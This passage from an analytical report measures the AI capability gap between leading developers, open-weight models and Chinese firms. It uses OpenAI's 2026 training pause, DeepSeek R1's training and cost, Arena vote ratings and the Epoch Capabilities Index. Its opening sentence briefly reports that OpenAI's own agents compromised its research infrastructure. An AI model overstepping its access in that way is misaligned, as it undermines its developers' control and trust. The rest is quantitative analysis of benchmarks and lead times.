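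OpenAI's figures also include evidence of what happens when a leading developer slows itself down. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. On 7 August it restricted its new Astra model further because the model might have critical cyber abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used by the training jobs it analysed fell by 59% for Astra-class models and rose by 17% for others, and the increase offset about 85% of the loss.

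In a growth model, a pause stops all of the leader's research, so each month of pause shortens the lead by a month. OpenAI's restrictions held back its most capable model, but its researchers had moved most of the chips to other work, so most of its research capacity stayed in use and its lead probably shrank by less than the length of the interruption. A safety pause that stopped all research would shorten the lead more, and would leave the chips idle unless the developer could use them for safety work.

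## DeepSeek R1 (2025): catching up through published methods and cheaper training

In growth models, spillover is a single rate that nobody has measured. DeepSeek's R1 is a concrete example of it. In September 2024 OpenAI presented a new kind of model and kept the method secret. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which it described as equally good, along with the model's weights and a paper on how to train it.

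### From o1-preview to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long written chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that the full o1, then unreleased, solved 74% of the problems on AIME, a maths competition for American high-school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

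OpenAI disclosed that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning and that scores rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning, but it did not publish the method in enough detail to copy. It hid the raw chains of thought from users, partly for "competitive advantage". Rivals still learned that the approach worked, and Bostrom had listed this kind of knowledge among the things that shrink a lead.

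Ten weeks later, DeepSeek (2024) put a preview of R1 online and claimed that it matched o1-preview on two maths tests. A user in the forum discussion *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights* agreed about the maths but found the preview worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story.

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek (2025) released the finished R1 under a licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it, and said its performance was "on par with OpenAI-o1".

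### How DeepSeek trained R1

The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes the training in detail. DeepSeek started from V3, a model that it had released in December 2024 after training it on 14.8 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. It then trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. At each step the model answered 32 questions in maths, coding or logic, 16 times each. A program checked each answer and gave a reward for a correct result and the right format. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared each answer with the other 15 to the same question:

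advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. GRPO takes less compute than PPO, the older standard algorithm, because PPO needs a second model of similar size to predict rewards.

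R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, without human-written examples of reasoning. But its answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It used the resulting model to help produce about 800,000 examples for another round of supervised training, and finished with more reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

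This method needs a good model to start from. If all 16 answers are wrong, comparing them can't show which line of reasoning was better. The chance that at least one of the 16 is correct is 93% when each attempt has a 15.6% chance of success, but only 15% when each has a 1% chance. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* makes the same general point, that reinforcement learning works much better on a strong base model. DeepSeek had also released V3, so other developers could start from the same model.

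### What the cost figures leave out

In September 2025 DeepSeek published its first figure for R1's training cost, $294,000, in the journal *Nature*. It assumes a rental price of $2 an hour for an H800, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The figure leaves out V3, whose costs DeepSeek had given in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
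| V3 | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to the $294,000, about 5% of the cost of V3. Including V3, the total is $5.9 million, which still excludes DeepSeek's trial runs for R1 on a smaller model and the research and tests that preceded V3.

V3's figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's design and predicts 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported.

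But the missing experiments can take a lot of compute. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the experiments behind another open model. To choose one setting for one stage of training, its developers tried four values, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. That is about 37,000 chip-hours, a quarter of R1's published total. Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of research compute at all three companies it could study, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax's spending fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't.

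The $294,000 is therefore the price of repeating DeepSeek's last step, from V3 to R1. That step raised the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 133.1 to 139.7. The frontier gained about 6 points a year before reasoning models, so DeepSeek made roughly a year of progress with 5% more compute. Aschenbrenner had left this kind of gain out of his count of effective compute.

### How others repeated it

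MiniMax, another Chinese company, released its own reasoning model, M1, in June 2025, within five months of R1. According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), M1's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $530,000. The budget was similar to that of DeepSeek, which had used the same number of chips for a little over half as many hours.

DeepSeek also offered a shortcut. It trained six smaller models, based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, on the 800,000 examples, and it allowed others to train on R1's outputs too. (It denies having trained R1 on rivals' outputs, though its researchers acknowledge that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.)

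Not every reasoning model released after R1 drew on the R1 paper. Google released a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking one day after R1, so Google must have worked out its method independently.

### Two dates of catch-up

DeepSeek bases its claim to have matched o1 on a comparison in its paper, where both models have scores on ten tests and each is ahead on five. R1 is slightly ahead on AIME, with 79.8% against 79.2%, and well behind on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, with 30% against 47%. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble getting access to the model from mainland China.

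The ECI gives a later date for DeepSeek matching o1. In Epoch AI's September 2026 table, o1 has 142.7 points and R1 has 139.7. Epoch's 90% ranges for the two scores do not quite overlap, so the difference is probably real.

| Model | Release | ECI | Months after o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | 142.7 | – |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 31 March 2025 | 144.6 | 3.4 |
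| R1, updated (DeepSeek) | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 | 7.2 |
| V3.2-Exp (DeepSeek) | 29 September 2025 | 145.0 | 9.4 |

By this table, DeepSeek took nine months to pass o1. It may have done so a little earlier, because the updated R1 was within the margin of error in May and Epoch has no score for V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August. Google took three and a half months, and Alibaba also passed o1 before DeepSeek did.

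The scores for o1 and R1 have to come from the same edition of the index. An earlier table from Epoch AI lists o1 at 140.6 points, and comparing that with R1's newer score would make the gap appear to be less than 1 point instead of 3.

DeepSeek's lag can correctly be put at one month or nine months, depending on the score at which it is measured. Among released models, o1 was the first to score above R1's 139.7, so DeepSeek was about a month behind at that score. It was nine months behind at o1's score. The choice of score matters especially when each developer's best score rises in steps.

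The one-month figure also leaves out the release gap that *AI 2027* suspected. OpenAI had a version of o1 that scored 74% on AIME by 12 September, 4.3 months before R1 came out. It had also announced a stronger model, o3, a month before R1, but didn't release it until April. A scenario that relied on DeepSeek's January announcement would have put the company much too close to the frontier.

### The access effect and the performance effect

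When training gets cheaper, it may seem obvious that the leader loses. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argued that it needn't. They write a model's performance p as a function of the money i that a developer spends on training compute:

p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Here f_h converts dollars into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Better chips improve f_h and better algorithms improve f_a. An earlier paper, *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), had described the same two consequences for data:

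- **Access effect:** a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.
- **Performance effect:** a given budget buys more performance, including for the largest spender.

If each tenfold increase in effective compute adds 10 points to a score, a leader that spends $1 billion on compute will be 10 points ahead of a follower that spends $100 million. If everyone's algorithms then become ten times as efficient, the follower reaches the leader's old score, but the leader also gains 10 points, so the gap stays the same.

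Pilz and colleagues wrote that the gap could shrink if performance approaches a ceiling, because the leader would have little room left to improve. It could grow if the leader raises its spending faster or keeps its improvements private.

After R1, both effects are visible. By the end of 2025, eight developers had released models that scored above o1, four of them Chinese. Users gained access as well: VentureBeat's *Open source DeepSeek R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* gives o1's price as $60 per million output tokens and R1's as $2.19. But the frontier kept moving, and DeepSeek didn't get closer to it:

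| Date | Best released model | DeepSeek's best model | Gap in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1, 142.7 | R1, 139.7 | 3.0 |
| September 2025 | GPT-5, 150.0 | V3.2-Exp, 145.0 | 5.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 | V4-Pro, 149.2 | 12.5 |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 | V4 Pro (August version), 155.2 | 7.3 |

At the frontier, then, the performance effect was stronger. The access effect was stronger further down, where only one company could reach o1's level at first but eight developers could match it within about a year. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* recalls that the investors who sold technology stocks when R1 came out feared for leaders such as Nvidia. They seem to have overlooked that cheaper training also helps whoever has the most chips.

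These scores can't show how much R1's paper contributed to either effect. Frontier scores had already begun rising faster, at 14 points a year instead of 6, with the first reasoning models in September 2024. Outsiders also don't know whether OpenAI or Google adopted any of DeepSeek's methods.

### Who publishes

DeepSeek could catch up partly because American companies once published their methods freely. R1 relies on the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and on chain-of-thought prompting. Google researchers published both. GRPO simplifies PPO, which came from OpenAI.

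That openness had largely ended by 2023. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4. They expected new algorithms to spread mainly through leaks, staff moves and independent discovery. R1 fits the pattern of independent discovery, but DeepSeek then published its findings.

Not all Chinese developers followed DeepSeek's example of releasing model weights, and some moved towards closed models in 2026. Alibaba had already tried both approaches in 2025, selling access to Qwen2.5-Max in January without releasing its weights, then releasing the weights of Qwen3-235B in April. Its best ECI scores in 2026 came from the Max line, with Qwen 3.8 Max reaching 156.4 in August.

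This shift makes commercial sense because a follower that publishes gains users and has few secrets to lose, but gives away more as it nears the front. Publication may therefore spread less know-how in a close race than one would expect from R1, and scenario writers shouldn't assume that today's open followers will stay open.

### Publication in months and in compute ratios

A scenario can represent publication as a delay d, the number of months before a follower is using the leader's methods. It includes the time until the methods become public and the time the follower needs to reproduce them. If algorithms improve by half an order of magnitude a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, the leader's advantage in algorithms is

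10^(0.5 × d/12).

The table combines this with a fourfold lead in chips. It assumes that effective compute grows tenfold a year and that reproducing a method takes five months, about the time between the releases of R1 and MiniMax's M1.

| Publication | Delay d | Advantage in algorithms | Lead in effective compute | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 5 months | 1.6× | 6.5× | 9.7 months |
| After a year | 17 months | 5.1× | 20× | 15.7 months |
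| None, and rediscovery takes two years | 24 months | 10× | 40× | 19.2 months |

Each month of delay adds only half a month to the lag, because algorithms supply half of the growth. Chips alone account for 7.2 months of the lag, and publication cannot remove that part.

R1 differs because its publisher, DeepSeek, was a follower. The release of R1 shortened d for developers behind DeepSeek and may also have helped the leader. An author could represent this by bringing the other followers within five months of DeepSeek's methods while keeping the leader's advantage over DeepSeek unchanged.

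The figures in the table also depend on the pace of research. If automation raised algorithmic progress to 5 orders of magnitude a year, a five-month delay would equal a factor of about 120 instead of 1.6.

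## Arena and the Stanford AI Index: the lead as a leaderboard gap

DeepSeek's R1 was one month or nine months behind o1, depending on the test score used. The most widely quoted figure for the American lead over China is instead based on votes at Arena, a website where people choose which of two AI models gave the better answer. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), used this measure to put the best American model 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, and described the gap as "effectively closed".

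### How votes become ratings

A visitor to Arena, which started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, types a question and gets answers from two models that the site doesn't name. The visitor then votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents, so Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used to rank athletes. It gives each model a rating R such that the chance of model A beating model B is

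1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Two models with the same rating each win half the time. A model 100 points ahead wins 64% of votes, and one 400 points ahead wins 91%. Arena picks the ratings that best fit all the votes at once. People often call these ratings Elo scores, after the chess system that Arena used at first.

The method can rate two models that have never been compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, each step is worth about 70 points, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This only works if preferences are consistent across pairs and the votes are a fair sample of each model's results. Singh, Nan and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Arena violated the second condition.

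### The published gaps, 2023 to 2026

Stanford HAI calculates the gap by subtracting the lower rating from the higher one and dividing by the lower. In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464, so the gap was 39/1,464, or 2.7%. The table also shows the leader's chance of winning a vote, calculated with the formula above. The figures for January 2024 come from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which gives no ratings for that month.

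| Date | Comparison | Gap in points | Gap in % | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Closed over open | 174 | 15.2 | 73% |
| January 2024 | Closed over open | – | 8.0 | – |
| January 2024 | US over China | – | 9.3 | – |
| August 2024 | Closed over open | 7 | 0.5 | 51% |
| February 2025 (2025 edition) | US over China, and closed over open | 23 | 1.7 | 53% |
| February 2025 (2026 edition) | US over China | 5 | 0.4 | 51% |
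| March 2026 | Closed over open | 49 | 3.4 | 57% |
| March 2026 | US over China | 39 | 2.7 | 56% |

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B brought open models almost level with closed ones in August 2024. Open models then fell behind again as American companies released closed models such as o1-preview and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two editions give different leads for February 2025. In the earlier edition, a Google model leads DeepSeek by 23 points, while in the 2026 edition, OpenAI's o1 leads by 5. One likely reason is that the 2026 edition uses ratings with "style control", a statistical adjustment for the length and formatting of answers. The 18-point difference between editions is larger than many of the trends that people read into these figures.

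The chapter's highlights give the same gap as 3.3%, not 3.4%. The difference probably comes from dividing the 49 points by the leader's rating instead of the follower's.

The gaps between American companies have also narrowed. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model was 205 points ahead of Google's, enough to win 76% of votes. By March 2026, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 22 points of each other, so the first would win only 53% of votes against the fourth.

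### What 2.7% is a percentage of

A gap of 2.7% on a rating near 1,500 is about 40 points. Putting 40 into the formula gives 1/(1 + 10^(−0.1)), or 56%. Users therefore have a real but small preference for the American model, with about 56 of every 100 choosing its answer and 44 choosing the Chinese model's.

The 2.7% figure isn't meaningful because the ratings, like temperatures in Celsius, have no natural zero. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's rating without changing any prediction. The gap would still be 39 points and the American model would still win 56% of votes, but the lead would fall to 1.6%. Subtracting 1,000 points instead would raise the lead to 8.4%.

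The same gap in points also becomes a smaller percentage as ratings rise. The 174 points that made up a 15.2% lead in 2023 would be an 11.9% lead over a follower rated 1,464, although the leader would win just as often. Part of any fall in the percentages since 2023 therefore comes from the scale, but most of it is real, since the gap in points fell too.

### Why the gap gives no lag in months

Converting a score gap into months requires a rate of progress. Arena's top rating rose from 1,322 in May 2023 to 1,503 in March 2026, or 64 points a year. At that rate, a 39-point gap equals a lag of about seven months. But the top rating rose only another 24 points by late November 2026, or about 36 a year. At that slower rate, the same gap would equal a lag of 13 months.

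Reading the lag directly from the board gives an even stranger result. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of Arena's rankings, lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 as the best Chinese model on the text board in the week to 22 November, with 1,488 points. Kimi K3 still ranks below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on 5 February. By this reading the Chinese lag is more than nine months, although the same board gives the "narrow" gap of 2.6%. But Anthropic would also have made no progress in those nine months, because its new Claude Fable 5.2 entered the board that week at 1,503, level with Opus 4.6.

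The more likely explanation is saturation. Once most models answer everyday questions well, voters can't easily tell which one is better, and few will spend an hour checking a difficult proof. Arena also barely separated another pair of Anthropic models. In the second half of 2026, it had Claude Fable 5 at 1,506 and Opus 4.6 at 1,505. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, Fable 5 scored 162.5 and Opus 4.6 scored 155.6, a difference of about half a year of progress at the recent pace.

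A narrow gap on Arena is therefore weak evidence that two developers are close. A wide gap is stronger evidence of a lead, because saturation can't easily explain a difference that casual users notice nearly three times out of four, as they did in 2023.

### Bloomberg's 6% and China Daily's 3%

The gaps of 6% and about 3% reported in 2026 come from the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence, not Arena. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the firm put the gap at 9% in May and 6% in June, after an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the firm's figure as "around 3 percent".

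The 3% figure is based on LiveBench, a test that scores models on questions and tasks. 观察者网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026) reports the underlying scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for the best Anthropic model. The June figure is probably based on LiveBench too, since Bloomberg's analysts cited LiveBench's ranking.

Percentage differences at least make sense here, because the scores have a true zero, which a model gets if all its answers are wrong. But the size of the gap still depends on whether one counts marks earned or marks lost. If the scores are percentages of the available marks, DeepSeek's model earned 3% fewer marks than Anthropic's and lost 14% more.

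The next table compares the two measures over 2026. The Arena gaps for July, August and November come from IT之家's weekly summaries, and the October gap comes from 杨's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026). The percentages follow Stanford's method.

| Time in 2026 | Arena text board, US over China | Bloomberg Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | 39 points, 2.7% (March) | 15% |
| May | – | 9% |
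| June | – | 6% |
| Early July | 30 points, 2.0% | – |
| Start of August | 13 points, 0.9% | – |
| September to October | 37 points, 2.5% (mid-October) | 3% |
| Late November | 39 points, 2.6% | – |

Bloomberg's gap fell by four-fifths between the start of the year and October. Arena's gap shrank in the summer, then returned almost exactly to its March level. In October the two percentages happened to be nearly the same, so they are easy to mistake for one measure. China Daily printed both 3% and Stanford's 2.7% in one article, and a reader who compared them would conclude that China had lost a little ground since March. The article also quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, a figure that neither percentage implies.

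The Next Web (2026) mixed measures in a different way, contrasting the 2.7% gap with gaps of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those figures match differences in test scores that Stanford HAI gave for the end of 2023, on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions. By the end of 2024 the gap on MMLU was 0.3 points. The gap has changed a lot since 2023 on either measure, but subtracting a gap on one measure from a gap on the other is meaningless.

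### Testing many versions and publishing one

Ratings can also mislead because some companies get more attempts than others. Singh and colleagues studied two million votes and 243 models from January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the board. They found that Arena let companies test several versions of a model in private and release only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

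A company that tests several versions of a model and publishes only the best rating will score higher on average, even if the versions are identical, because ratings depend partly on luck. If the versions' ratings have a standard deviation of s points, the best of 2 will average about 0.6 × s above the mean, the best of 10 about 1.5 × s and the best of 50 about 2.2 × s.

How much this matters depends on the spread, s, which the two sides dispute. Singh and colleagues write in one place that testing 10 versions in their simulation raised the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raised it by about 50. The first figure requires an s of about 65 and the second an s of about 27. Arena replied, fairly, that the simulation's spread was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes came in.

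Arena's 11 points imply an s of about 5, which is roughly what luck alone would produce, judging by the ±10 margin that the July 2026 board gave a model with 3,750 votes. So Arena's estimate seems to describe versions that are equally good. Real versions differ in quality, and a company can choose the one voters like best.

Singh and colleagues tested both cases on the live site. Two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine between them. Arena correctly pointed out that the identical copies' scores were within each other's margins of error, but a company that can choose which score to publish can still keep the higher one, at least until new votes correct it. The 38-point gap between the two different versions is also uncertain, but it is about as large as the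 gap between the United States and China in March 2026.

New votes won't remove an advantage that comes from picking the version voters really prefer. Arena sees this as a service because it helps companies find their best model. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, objected that Arena's first reply had skipped the main point, that companies could submit dozens of models and hide the losing scores. Both positions are reasonable, but they rest on different ideas of what the ratings measure. Picking the favourite does no harm if a rating measures what users like, but if it measures how capable a developer is, a company with 27 attempts will look stronger than an equally capable company with one.

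The bias probably favoured the Americans in the US–China gap, since Singh and colleagues named Meta, Google, OpenAI and Amazon as the main beneficiaries. Arena answered that any developer could test as many versions as its systems could handle, that the policy had been public since March 2024, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional until they had 2,000 fresh votes. Private testing could account for part of a 39-point gap, but nobody has shown how much.

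Companies also learn from the votes and questions they collect. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. The experiment shows that training can adapt a model to Arena-style questions, but not how many rating points the model would gain.

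### Style and missing models

Arena voters reward answers that look good as well as correct ones. The best-known case is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which reached second place in April 2025 with a version tuned for conversation. Users who tried the public version wondered how it had ranked so high. Surge AI, which sells data for training AI, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. The check was small and Surge has a commercial interest in expert judges, so the exact share isn't reliable. Style control removes the effect of length and formatting, but it doesn't detect false answers that sound confident.

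Arena publishes scores only for models that the public can use, so the leader looks weaker than it is when its best model is unreleased. Arena may have votes on unreleased models from private tests, but outsiders can't see those votes.

Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Open models made up 64% of those it had dropped without notice. Once a model is retired, its rating rests on votes against older opponents.

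Models also join Arena's boards at different times. Claude Opus 5 led the board for front-end code (the visible part of websites) by 2 August 2026, but Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) dates its arrival on the search board to 13 October. This kind of timing partly explains the summer's narrowest gap on the text board. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max entered at 1,496 in the week to 2 August, 13 points behind the leader, IT之家 reported. By mid-October, more votes had lowered its score to 1,483, and Google's new Gemini 4 Argon had raised the top score to 1,525.

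### The first place that "erased" America's lead

In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* said that America's "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone". The article relied largely on two Arena results. Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on front-end code, and it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on the text board.

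The text result was weaker than it sounds. In the week before Kimi K3 arrived, the top five listed by IT之家 included Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 but not the newer Opus 4.8. In November Opus 4.8 was 27th, with 1,482 points, far below both of its predecessors. Kimi K3 had therefore beaten a model that voters liked less than earlier versions. According to IT之家, Kimi K3 was only in the top ten on text, and Stegmüller (2026) noted in *Kimi K3* that it was still behind the best American models overall.

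Kimi K3 did hold first place on the front-end code board, but only briefly. By the week to 2 August, Claude Opus 5 led with 1,705 points to Kimi K3's 1,676. In mid-November, IT之家 reported that the best Chinese model on that board was in 12th place. Anthropic must already have had some version of Opus 5 when Axios wrote that the lead was gone, since the model topped the board about two weeks later.

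The July ranking was useful to companies that build websites because it showed that users slightly preferred Kimi K3's pages to those of any American model on the board. Axios put Kimi K3's price 40% below Opus 4.8's. The ranking also showed that a Chinese developer could have the best public model for one kind of task. An author who assumes an American lead in everything should take that into account.

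But a scenario about automated research depends on who has the best system for doing AI research and how long a rival would need to match it. Votes on web pages don't measure either. Axios compared the ranking with estimates that China was six to twelve months behind, but a rank can't confirm or refute a lag in months. A model can rank first by a single point, and its rank is the same whether its rivals are a week or a year from overtaking it.

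## The Epoch Capabilities Index: turning scores into months

Unlike Arena, Epoch AI states the lag in months. It counts the days since the frontier matched the follower's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The four-month lag for open-weight models that counted against Aschenbrenner's forecast comes from this method, but the same data also support figures of six and seven months.

### From many benchmarks to one scale

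Single benchmarks saturate as models improve, much as Arena's votes did, so the index joins benchmarks of different difficulty. For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that relates capability to the expected score. The usual form of such a curve is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise.

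Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 130, a hard one has 155, and a is 0.2 for both. A model at 150 would score 98% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. A model at 160 would gain less than two percentage points on the easy test but would reach 73% on the hard one. (These numbers are invented.)

Epoch estimates benchmark difficulties from the data. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, much as shared opponents link two models on Arena, so GPT-4 and a 2026 model can be on one scale without sharing a test. By June 2026 the index used 41 benchmarks. A model needs at least four scores to get a rating. Because developers may report only their best results, Epoch adds scores from its own tests and independent leaderboards. Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the method, and some DeepMind safety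 researchers helped write it. Epoch AI has full rights over the index.

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

### Counting the days

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score so far, found the most recent day on which the leading model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. The gap averaged four months.

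To decide what is "significantly better", Epoch redraws its benchmark scores at random many times, repeating some and leaving others out, and recalculates the index each time. If the open model beats an old leader in at least 5% of these redraws, it counts as having caught up. Under a stricter rule, where the open model's score must be higher, the average lag is six months.

Epoch had published two earlier averages, each with a different rule:

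| Comparison | Period | Average lag | Average gap | What counts as catching up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese behind American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) | – | A score within 1 point |
| Open-weight behind the frontier | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3.5 months | 7 points | No statistically significant difference |
| Open-weight behind the frontier | January to May 2026 | 4 months | 8 points | Winning at least 5% of redraws |

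Epoch AI's estimate of how far open models lag rose from about three months to four, which doesn't establish that they have fallen further behind, though they may have slipped slightly. The 90% range for the earlier figure runs from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and Epoch also changed the calculation. The earlier method averaged over capability levels, so each catch-up counted once, on the day it happened. The newer one averages over days, so the lag keeps growing until the next open model comes out.

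The Chinese average of seven months is harder to interpret. Epoch AI remarked that the Chinese gap closely resembles the open-weight one, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet the Chinese average is twice the open-weight average of 3.5 months. This is partly because the Chinese average uses a one-point margin, which is usually harder to meet than the open-weight average's statistical test with wide error ranges. It is also partly because some of the best open models were American. Until September 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, which briefly brought the open-weight lag to zero. By 2025 the leading Chinese and open models were largely the same, so the difference between the two averages does not mean that Chinese models were months behind open ones.

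The four-month minimum also seems to conflict with DeepSeek's R1, which came out one month after OpenAI's o1 and had beaten every model before o1. Epoch most likely counted from the release of the last American model that the Chinese one had matched, which for R1 was o1-mini, released 4.3 months earlier.

### Why eight points can be four, six or seven months

The frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models. At that rate, a gap of 8 points is 8/14 of a year, or about seven months. Epoch's figure of four months would require the frontier to gain 24 points a year.

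Comparing two models helps explain the difference. In the edition of the index that Epoch used for its 2026 estimate, the best open model in May was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with 151.6 points, and the leader was GPT-5.5 Pro, with 159.4. Kimi K2.6's score was higher than every record set before 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5. The next records were 154.2 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December and 155.9 for GPT-5.3 Codex on 5 February.

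| Rule | Count starts | Lag on 1 May 2026 | Lag on 28 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of redraws, if these can't separate Kimi K2.6 from GPT-5.2 Pro | 5 February 2026 | 2.8 months | 3.7 months |
| Higher score required | 18 November 2025 | 5.4 months | 6.3 months |
| Gap in points, at 14 points a year | – | 6.6 months | 6.6 months |

The 5% rule favors the follower because the open model needs only a small chance of being as good as an old leader, and uncertain scores make that easier. A model with few benchmark results can therefore look closer to the frontier than one that Epoch has tested thoroughly. Requiring the open model to win 95% of redraws would be just as defensible and would give a lag of more than six months. Six months is the neutral figure, and a scenario that uses four months is using the low end of the range.

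The other two rules differ because the frontier moves in jumps. Gemini 3 Pro scored almost two points higher than Kimi K2.6, so a smooth trend line would have reached Kimi K2.6's score some weeks before Gemini 3 Pro came out. Between releases, the count of days also grows while the gap in points stays the same.

The gap in points is also less stable. Epoch recalculates every score when it adds results, so a score can change even when the model hasn't. By September 2026, Epoch listed GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.7 and Kimi K2.6 at 151.0. Their gap had grown from 7.8 points to 10.7, which at 14 points a year raises the lag from 6.6 months to 9.2. The stricter count of days didn't change, because Kimi K2.6 was still below Gemini 3 Pro and above every earlier record. The new edition also had narrower error ranges, and those of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro no longer overlapped, so under the 5% rule the lag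 on 1 May would almost certainly rise from 2.8 months to at least 4.6.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects more broadly that, as with IQ, modelling assumptions determine the size of a point on the index, so a rise from 130 to 140 needn't equal one from 150 to 160. This weakens any statement about gaps in points, including the conversion at 14 points a year. It affects a count of days much less, because that count depends only on which model scored higher. Stretching the top half of the scale to twice its length would double every gap there without changing any dates.

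### Chinese models up to September 2026

Epoch's average for China ends in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet passed OpenAI's o3. The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 make it possible to continue the count. This table lists each American record since the first reasoning models that a Chinese model had passed by then, using the stricter rule:

| American record | Date | First Chinese model with a higher score | Months later |
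|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 3.8 |
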